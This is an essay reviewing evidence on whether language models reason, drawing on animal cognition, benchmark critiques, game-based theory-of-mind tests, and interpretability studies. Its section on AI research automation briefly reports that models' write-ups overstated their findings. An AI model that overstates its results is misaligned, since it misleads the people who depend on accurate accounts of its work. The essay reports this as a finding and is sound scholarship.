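In the first experiment, GPT-4o received a prompt with the six neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items and answered questions about every combination. The prompt expressed the relation with either the word "bigger" or the symbol ">". The items were animals in their real order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of eight characters. If the model applied a general rule of transitivity, neither the wording nor the choice of items should have affected its answers.

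The second experiment resembled pigeon training. On each trial, GPT-4o saw two unrelated words, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. The experiment used seven words in a hidden order, and the model had ten trials with each of the six neighbouring pairs. It then had to choose between words it had not seen together, such as B and F, the second and sixth in the order. Rane and colleagues repeated this ten times with the words in different arrangements.

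| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four items, direct question (A or C, B or D) | 100% |
| Seven animals in their real order | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Seven words learned from feedback | 40%, about chance |

GPT-4o scored 92% with random strings, whose order it could only have got from the prompt. This counts against Rane and colleagues' conclusion that the model lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences. The first experiment shows that the model's knowledge of animals interfered with its reading of the premises, but people's knowledge also interferes with their reasoning, as Russin and colleagues found with the shuffled weights.

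In the second experiment, GPT-4o learned the correct word in each pair within three to five trials, but then chose at random between B and F. Pigeons usually choose B, the correct answer. Wynne's associative models also pass this test, so failing it is not evidence that a system merely associates. If anything, GPT-4o failed to do what a simple associative learner does. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, so no value built up gradually to favour B.

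GPT-4o may also have lacked a reason to draw the inference. Allen observes that this kind of training doesn't imply that the stimuli form an order, since an experimenter who has rewarded A over B, B over C and C over D could then reward D over A. A careful reasoner who had learned six arbitrary facts about pairs of words might therefore conclude nothing about a seventh pair. To test whether GPT-4o was unable to make the inference or only lacked a reason to, experimenters could tell it that the words had a hidden order, or let it complete several such series first.

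In all six conditions of the first experiment, GPT-4o was more accurate when items were further apart, as pigeons and monkeys are. Most of the models that Russin and colleagues tested on new premises showed the opposite pattern. The two studies used different models, prompts and items, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. A pattern found in one language model may not hold for others.

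### Do brain systems mark the limit of association?

All these experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers agreed where association stops. The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues argue that such a point exists, and that evidence from the brain shows where it is. They complain that researchers have stretched the idea of association until it can cover almost anything.

Smith and colleagues describe a dolphin that had to distinguish a tone of 2,100 hertz from lower tones and could also decline a trial. He declined most often around 2,085 hertz, where he could barely hear the difference. An associative explanation is that those tones had become unpleasant because they led to mistakes. Smith and colleagues reply that he could hardly have learned to dislike a particular tone that he couldn't tell from its neighbours. They think he was responding to his own uncertainty.

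One proposal is to reserve the term "associative learning" for processes with certain properties. When an animal learns through reward to give a particular response to a particular stimulus, it relies on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. A reward releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that have just been active. The dopamine must arrive quickly, and in one experiment it did not strengthen the connections when it came more than two seconds late. An experimenter should therefore be able to switch this system off by delaying the feedback, and see what the animal can do without it.

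Researchers have asked people to sort boxes into two categories by taking into account both the size of each box and the density of its dots. With immediate feedback, participants learned gradually and couldn't say how they did it. With delayed feedback, they learned less well, and many more of them adopted a simple rule such as "the big ones belong in category B". People can still use such a rule when feedback is delayed because they can hold it in mind.

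Smith and colleagues report a similar division in classical conditioning. If a tone stops shortly before a puff of air hits the eye, people learn to blink at the tone only if they notice that it predicts the puff, and patients with damage to the hippocampus learn very poorly. If the tone continues until the puff arrives, learning seems to require neither awareness nor the hippocampus.

Smith and colleagues had macaques judge whether a display was sparse or dense, and let them decline a trial if they were unsure. Giving the monkeys something else to remember at the same time disrupted their use of the "unsure" response far more than their judgements of sparse and dense. This suggests that declining a trial relied on working memory in a way that the ordinary judgements did not.

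There is good evidence for different learning systems, but it is more doubtful that the boundary between them separates associative from non-associative learning. Psychologists since Pavlov have called conditioning associative even when there is a gap in time between the stimulus and the outcome. Rats also learn to avoid a flavour when illness follows hours later, and hardly anyone attributes this to reasoning. The boundary would depend largely on how we define association if we reclassified the first case as non-associative and made an exception for the second. A change in which brain region the learning depends on shows that an animal has switched to another process, but researchers need further experiments to establish what that process computes.

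The approach is most useful when combined with a behavioural test. Allen describes a 1997 study in which rats with damage to the hippocampus could still learn which odour to choose in each training pair but, unlike intact rats, could not choose correctly between B and D. In people, disrupting memory can have the opposite effect. Russin and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning a series. They did better on the new pairs than people who had not taken it, though each group had only 11 people. Trying to memorise the pairs consciously may have interfered with learning the order gradually.

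Even pigeons differ from one another in how they make transitive choices. Lazareva's laboratory reports in Drake University's *relational learning* that damage to the hippocampus impaired transitive choice in pigeons that had not been relying on associative strategies, but did not affect it in those that had. Both groups would have passed the same test before the operation.

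## What success and failure on tests show about language models

A tutor whose student does well on arithmetic tests will naturally conclude that the student has learned arithmetic. If the student then scores at chance on another teacher's tests, the tutor will look for a different explanation of the earlier scores. Perhaps the student cheated, or the tutor kept reusing questions and the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to introduce what they call the robustness strategy, a common argument against crediting language models with cognitive abilities:

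1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The argument works like a transfer test with pigeons, but is harder to apply to a language model. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a question is new to the model. Researchers can write new questions, but a story with only the names changed is nearly the same story. They have no agreed measure of how different a problem must be before memory of similar ones stops helping.

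Few tasks require only one ability. Someone who is good at arithmetic can still fail a sum written in Roman numerals. Failing a task is evidence that the test-taker lacks an ability only if the task required little else, and many disputes about language models are over whether a task meets that condition.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, puzzles such as this: if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*. GPT-3 beat the average score of 57 students on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

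But few sequences are as common in training text as the alphabet, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled it and also tried jumps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2 to 20 letters to new places, or replaced the alphabet with a series of symbols, and told the solver the new order. If the alphabet begins *a u c d e*, for example, *aucd* should change to *auce*. On simple puzzles, people remained accurate, while the models' accuracy fell sharply.

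This seems a clear success for the robustness strategy, but not all of Lewis and Mitchell's results suggest that the models were relying on familiar material. In another task, models and people filled in the blank in a grid of digits. Moving the blank away from its usual corner hurt the models' performance but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. A model that depended on having seen similar strings of digits should have done worse with the symbols.

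Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. 46% of its errors came from following a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

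The reply is persuasive that GPT-4 can solve the puzzles, but less persuasive that trouble with counting explains the earlier failures. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it didn't have the code tool. When it had the tool, it usually wrote out its reasoning as well, which alone could have helped. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could generally name the next letter in a new alphabet, and many of the simple puzzles required little more than that.

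Tests of newer models suggest that the old result reflected the models available at the time. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles each in Webb and colleagues' shuffled alphabet. For comparison, people in the earlier study scored 51.5% on the version with jumps of two.

| Model | Jumps of one letter | Jumps of two letters |
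|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 clearly does not need the ordinary alphabet, but the test may no longer measure what Hodel and West designed it to measure, because Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, which had been public for years. Some of the other scores also hide odd gaps in performance. Qwen3.8-27B got most of the other puzzles right but repaired only 3% of sequences with a wrong letter when the letters were two places apart. Its average of 62.7% is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular puzzle.

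### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticize researchers for applying this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. These researchers readily suspect that a success does not reflect competence, but treat a failure as showing a lack of competence.

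Researchers have made the same mistake with animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments in which a person put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed a dog the empty container. Dogs searched badly, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the moving container had distracted the dogs, and dogs did better on other tests of the same ability.

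A language model can fail a test because of the form of the question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They asked some models outright which sentence was better, and also checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The probabilities often showed a sensitivity to grammar that the answers did not. To answer, a model has to understand a question about grammar, which most people who speak grammatically never have to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of false belief, where a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability.

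Models can also fail because of how text is split into tokens. Models that could write essays became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, and Grzankowski and colleagues compare its failure to a problem of perception. Long numbers cause similar trouble. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into pieces that do not line up with its hundreds and thousands. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

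A model may also need more computation than a test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the researcher chooses before it answers. In one sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars because one of the two "were too big", and the model had to fill in which. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights and the question had not changed, so a researcher who stopped early would have been wrong to say that the model could not solve the problem.

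Comparisons with people can be unfair for the same reasons. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A defender of language models could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on some obstacle. This excuse is convincing only if it implies that the model will succeed once the obstacle is removed, and if removing it does not also give away the answer. Lampinen's examples meet these conditions reasonably well, since he also tried sentences nested more deeply than the ones people had faced. Webb and colleagues' experiment meets them less clearly because the researchers changed two things at once.

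Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it does the task differently from a person. In their view, a model with a general method for addition can add, even if no human uses that method. This seems right for abilities defined by their results, as addition is. Their view is harder to apply to abilities like empathy, because what we mean by empathy includes how someone reaches the right response.

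### Mistakes that people also make

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists say that a familiar pattern prompted the answer before people had checked the details. They do not conclude that these people cannot understand questions.

Language models have made a very similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when someone changed the riddle to say that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Some people took this as proof that the models only regurgitate text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it could be a version of the Moses illusion,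 in which the mistake arises because the question so closely resembles a familiar one.

People make other systematic errors in reasoning. For example, they often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Psychologists take this as evidence of a misleading shortcut rather than a general inability to judge probabilities. By the same standard, one kind of error from a language model should not settle whether it reasons.

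The comparison with people has limits, because we already have plenty of independent evidence that people can reason, so one odd mistake hardly affects our confidence. With a language model, it is disputed whether the successes show reasoning. The model's failure on the altered surgeon riddle also counts against its reliability, whatever explains it, because a person who had read that version carefully would rarely insist on the old answer. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests the fair rule of discounting slips in both people and machines or in neither.

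### Right answers from unintended rules

A test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. A driving test has it to the extent that people who pass can drive safely on other roads. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post about her 2025 keynote to AI researchers, Melanie Mitchell argued that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in the real world.

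Her main example was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet designed ARC to test whether a machine could learn new rules from basic ideas such as object, number and shape. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC, a simpler set of these puzzles. About a year later, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles.

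Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, then tested whether models like o3 solved such puzzles by grasping the intended idea. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 concepts such as "above and below" and "inside and outside", and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. The models usually received the grids as tables of numbers, with a number for each colour. At its medium setting, o3 got 77% of the answers right, slightly more than the 73% people had scored with pictures.

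The rules reflected less well on the models. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule amounted to that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fits every example, but only because the colour codes happened to fall in an order that made it work. In the new grid they did not, so Gemini got it wrong. On another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude and Gemini used a complicated rule about how often each number occurred, and both got the right answer.

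In her post about the keynote, Mitchell reported that when models gave the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the detailed results, about 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. But Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, often because the rule was missing or unclear. People stated the intended rule about 91% of the time if those answers are left out, but about 74% if they count as failures to state it, which removes most of the gap between people and models.

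People also saw colours, while the models were given numbers. People might have used numerical shortcuts too if they had been given tables, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues respond that they are disputing the claim that a high score on these tables shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence against that claim is strong, but it is much weaker evidence that the models were not reasoning. Someone who finds a complicated rule that fits several examples has drawn an inference, though not the one the designers intended.

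When the same models were given the same puzzles as pictures, their scores understated their ability instead of overstating it. o3 with access to code tools produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the right grid for 6% and stated the rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models.

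### From stories about beliefs to games

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. Suppose a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and someone who has never looked inside picks it up. A child who understands false beliefs will say that this person expects chocolate.

After language models began to pass such tests, the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that trivial alterations made them fail. In one alteration, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. Later models did well on many standard stories but also made mistakes on modified or more complicated ones. The dispute was much like the one over analogies. One side said that the models had learned a type of story, and the other said that a few failures did not cancel the successes.

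Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to avoid this problem by using games in which a player does better by anticipating the opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. A program played the employer, learning from the player's choices and taking account of what the player was likely to expect. Each game had 150 rounds.

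| Player | Average payoff, from 0 to 1 | Rounds in which it chose to work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict the employer first | 0.56 | 47% |

GPT-4.1 rarely chose to work unless prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. That instruction raised its score from far below people's to about the same level, so the first score had badly understated what it could do. But a better score does not always come from better prediction. The same instruction also improved the payoffs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions of the employer's choice were worse than chance.

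Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared each player's choices with several mathematical models. One learned only which choices had been rewarded, much like the associative learners in animal studies. Another tracked the employer's habits, and the most sophisticated also accounted for how the player's own choices would influence the employer. This last model fitted people and GPT-5 best, although it predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice less often than it did. For GPT-4.1 without the added instruction, the reward learner fitted best, but still poorly. It predicted work in 59% of rounds, but GPT-4.1 worked in only 5%, so failing to anticipate an opponent did not make GPT-4.1 a simple associative learner.

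In a second experiment, GPT-5 and people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. It also did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

This is better evidence than a story with a well-known plot, because the player has to respond to an opponent over many rounds. Still, GPT-5 had no time limit and saw a written record of the last ten rounds. People had no such record and, in rock-paper-scissors, had three seconds to choose. The sample of 2,099 artificial players is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it consists of repeated runs of a few models. Because every opponent was a program, a player could have succeeded by predicting its moves without attributing any beliefs to it.

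### Matching people's answers

A language model can also succeed by answering as people do, including when people are wrong or when there is no right answer. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments on common sense from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Participants in these experiments judged, for example, how much blame someone deserved or what would happen to a moving object.

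The main measure was R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Wu and colleagues also compared one half of the human participants with the other to see how high a score was realistic.

| Type of experiment | Best model | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
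| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Faulty experiments do not seem to explain the gap between models and people. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the originals with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Memory of the published papers doesn't seem to have helped the models much. Gemini could name the source paper for 17% of the experiments it was asked about, but it did not match people significantly better when its guess was closer to the right title.

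A low R² does not mean that a model reasons badly. In 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini scored 73% and people 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the other experiments have no answer key, so a model that assigns blame differently from the average participant has not necessarily made a mistake. But Wu and colleagues' results make it risky to use a language model as a stand-in for people, however well it does in exams.

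Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to make a language model more humanlike by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further, directly on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices so well that the researchers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a good match with people's choices is unsurprising when a system has been trained to reproduce them. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from humanlike behaviour that a system uses humanlike mechanisms. An aeroplane can fly, for example, but its engines do not explain how birds fly.

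They focus on the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate habit from planning. The player picks one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. The player then picks an alien, who may have treasure. Suppose you take the red rocket, which usually goes to planet A, and it takes you to planet B, where you find treasure. Out of habit, you would repeat the rewarded choice and take the red rocket again, but if you planned using your knowledge of the routes, you would switch to the blue rocket, because it is more likely to get you back to planet B. People use a mix of habit and planning.

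Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur could predict people's choices even when the task's story used magic carpets instead of rockets. Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether ordinary language models could do nearly as well without special training if they could look up information about the task's rewards. Each predictor's score is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. A score of *s* corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−*s*).

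| Predictor | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with lookup | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with lookup | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of habit and planning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a score close to Centaur's requires no special insight into human thought. But the comparison is rough, because they estimated the ordinary models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times and took Centaur's directly from the model. More seriously, when they removed information about the current trial's reward from the lookup material, the two models they retested did little better than chance.

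Their general objection does not depend on these numbers, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. But it applies to Centaur as a theory of *human* cognition, and leaves open whether Centaur has any cognition of its own. Da Pelo and colleagues also rate Centaur's "cognitive plausibility" at 0.42 out of 1, partly because its memory, unlike human working memory, is not limited to three or four items. That is a reasonable criticism of a model of people, but Millière and Rathkopf would call it chauvinism to conclude from it that Centaur cannot plan.

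### What new mathematics rules out

All these tests have known answers, or at least known types of answer, so a determined sceptic can suspect that the training text contained something similar. In late 2026, AI systems produced results for which this was impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s.

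The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, too, the formula for the permanent is the one for the determinant with every minus sign changed to plus. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs establish that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that the program Lean can check line by line.

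The training data could not have contained this solution, because no one had found it yet. This matters for the argument in Konigsberg (2026), *Beyond Behavior*, that tests of behaviour alone can never establish reasoning or understanding. It draws on Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Such a machine could pass any test without thinking, but somebody would first have to fill in the table. Block's thought experiment is still a good reason to deny that intelligent behaviour guarantees intelligence, but a lookup table is not a plausible explanation of how a machine proved something that nobody knew how to prove.

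A proof is also better evidence than a correct grid in ConceptARC, where a wrong rule can give the right answer. Every line of a checked proof has to follow from what came before, so the proof is a piece of reasoning. A deflationist has to explain how a process that does not reason could have produced it.

Some explanations of this kind remain possible. A system might generate a huge number of attempts and use a checker to discard the bad ones. Random attempts would never be enough, so it would still need to recognise promising steps, but it might do this the way AlphaGo's network recognises promising moves. Supporters of the second view would say that this is a way of reasoning. Or the system might have combined methods from existing papers, but mathematicians do that too, and the combination would still be new. The proofs also don't show whether a system understands mathematics in any richer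 sense, or whether it can reason as well about anything else.

Language models may do unusually well at mathematics because a program can check the results and developers can reward a model for correct ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on a less well-defined problem: inventing a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their findings.

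Under the robustness strategy, this failure should reduce our confidence that language models have a general ability to discover things. It gives us almost no evidence about whether the systems that produced the proofs were reasoning, because skill at proofs is not enough for research that also requires choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task but did not fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so we cannot tell from their scores whether they would have invented it.

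## What a system's insides and training can show

A test score alone cannot tell us whether a system worked out an answer or already had it. Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that looks up its replies takes this problem to its limit. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. If the judge cannot tell which is which, Turing suggested, we should treat the machine as thinking. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that passing such a test could never be enough:

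1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team could in principle write down every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store this list. Whenever the judge typed something, it would find a stored conversation that began the same way and type the next line.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team had thought of every reply.
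5. So sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces them.

One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. A defender of the definition could add that an intelligent system must manage without such a vast store, but this makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system, which is Block's own view.

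The machine also cannot generalise beyond what the team wrote down, so it would have no reply if the judge continued past the hour. Block answers that people cannot go on forever either. Saying that a person would go on if they had unlimited time and memory describes the mechanisms of a mind instead of its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence.

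Language models are not tables of this kind because, as Millière and Buckner point out, they can write text that is not in their training data. Block also allows that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent, and that a machine that learned and solved problems would have intelligence of its own.

Turing defended his test by arguing that we cannot inspect other people's minds either. Konigsberg replies that we know much more about people than how they behave. When someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system like ours and grew up learning what pain is. With a machine, we have to find out how it works and how it came to work that way.

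### Does training explain the behaviour away?

Developers know what they trained a language model to do. The etiological strategy is the argument that this training history explains the model's behaviour and so removes the reason to credit it with a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish four versions of the argument by what each appeals to and what it concludes.

| Appeals to | Conclusion: a mental explanation is unnecessary | Conclusion: a mental explanation is impossible |
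|---|---|---|
| Training | The model reports feelings because it learned from text full of such reports | The model never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener, so it cannot understand language |
| Mechanism | The model makes assertions by predicting tokens, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs | The model only multiplies tables of numbers and has no body, so it cannot feel pain |

The arguments in the middle column succeed only if the alternative explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that most of them meet these requirements. Predicting the next token covers a huge variety of tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" means doing a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means drawing a conclusion. A model might therefore get better at prediction by learning to reason. Grzankowski and colleagues accept,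 however, that the two explanations compete in the case of feelings.

The training explanation predicts very little, although a sceptic can say that it is better because it assumes less. It is equally true of a model that will fail an altered story about false beliefs and of one that will pass it. Lind's explanation of the ravens doesn't have this weakness, because his model implies particular mistakes and consists of two tables of values that anyone can inspect.

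The arguments in the right-hand column rest on disputed premises about what minds require, such as a body. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks something. For example, a model trained on human ratings of its answers may have learned to represent what its readers want.

Many of these arguments rest on the assumption that a training objective determines the process that meets it. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the "redescription fallacy" when it leads people to say that a language model is just a next-token predictor. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues which shows that the same objective can lead to different processes.

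Nanda's team trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it was accurate on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it now placed numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network then lost its memorised answers.

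The network went from remembering answers to calculating them, though its training objective and examples stayed the same. Someone who knew only how it was trained could not have said which it was doing.

### Reading information and showing that a network uses it

Researchers often study a network with a probe, a separate and usually much simpler program that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. For example, to test whether a language model keeps track of the subject in "The keys to the cabinet are", they record the model's activity for many sentences and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information.

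But the model may not use the information. To find out, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number made language models worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Millière and Buckner also suggest a test for whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose it wrongly writes "The keys to the cabinet is". If the probe decodes "singular" from the model's activity, and changing only that part of the activity to "plural" makes the model write "are", then the error probably came from a false representation of the subject. This matters because a belief must be capable of being false.

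### A board inside a network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea of an internal model with a story about the board game Othello. A bird outside your window calls out moves that are nearly always legal in the game you are playing. You then find that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that shows the exact position on your board. You would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the game. You could check by moving a seed and listening to whether the bird's next call suited the new position.

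In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that they had trained on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or any depiction of the board. Othello has 64 squares and a move can flip many pieces at once, so which moves are legal depends in a complicated way on the moves played so far. Othello-GPT still learned to predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

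When Li's team altered the network's activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, even when no real game could reach it. The team also trained a network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and it did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves. Later researchers avoided this problem with a simpler, linear probe, which adds up the network's activity with fixed weights. It could recover the board only when they labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Changing the activity along the directions the probe found also changed the predicted moves.

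The result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Even when a network's board representations for two versions looked only moderately alike, researchers could use the representation from one version to alter the other version's about as effectively as with that version's own. Comparing how representations look can therefore miss that they have the same function.

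Othello-GPT is hard to describe as a set of links between past moves and next moves, because it represents the board in between. This is evidence of an internal model but not of planning, since the network only predicts which moves are legal, not which would help win the game.

Much of what the network does may still depend on narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. According to research that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, the second step relies on thousands of separate rules instead of a few general principles. Such a rule might apply to only one square and one arrangement of the pieces around it.

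### Sums from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models solved simple arithmetic problems mostly by applying narrow rules. To find which components mattered, they gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a different problem, and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, which they examined most closely, a small part of the model accounted for 96% of its performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

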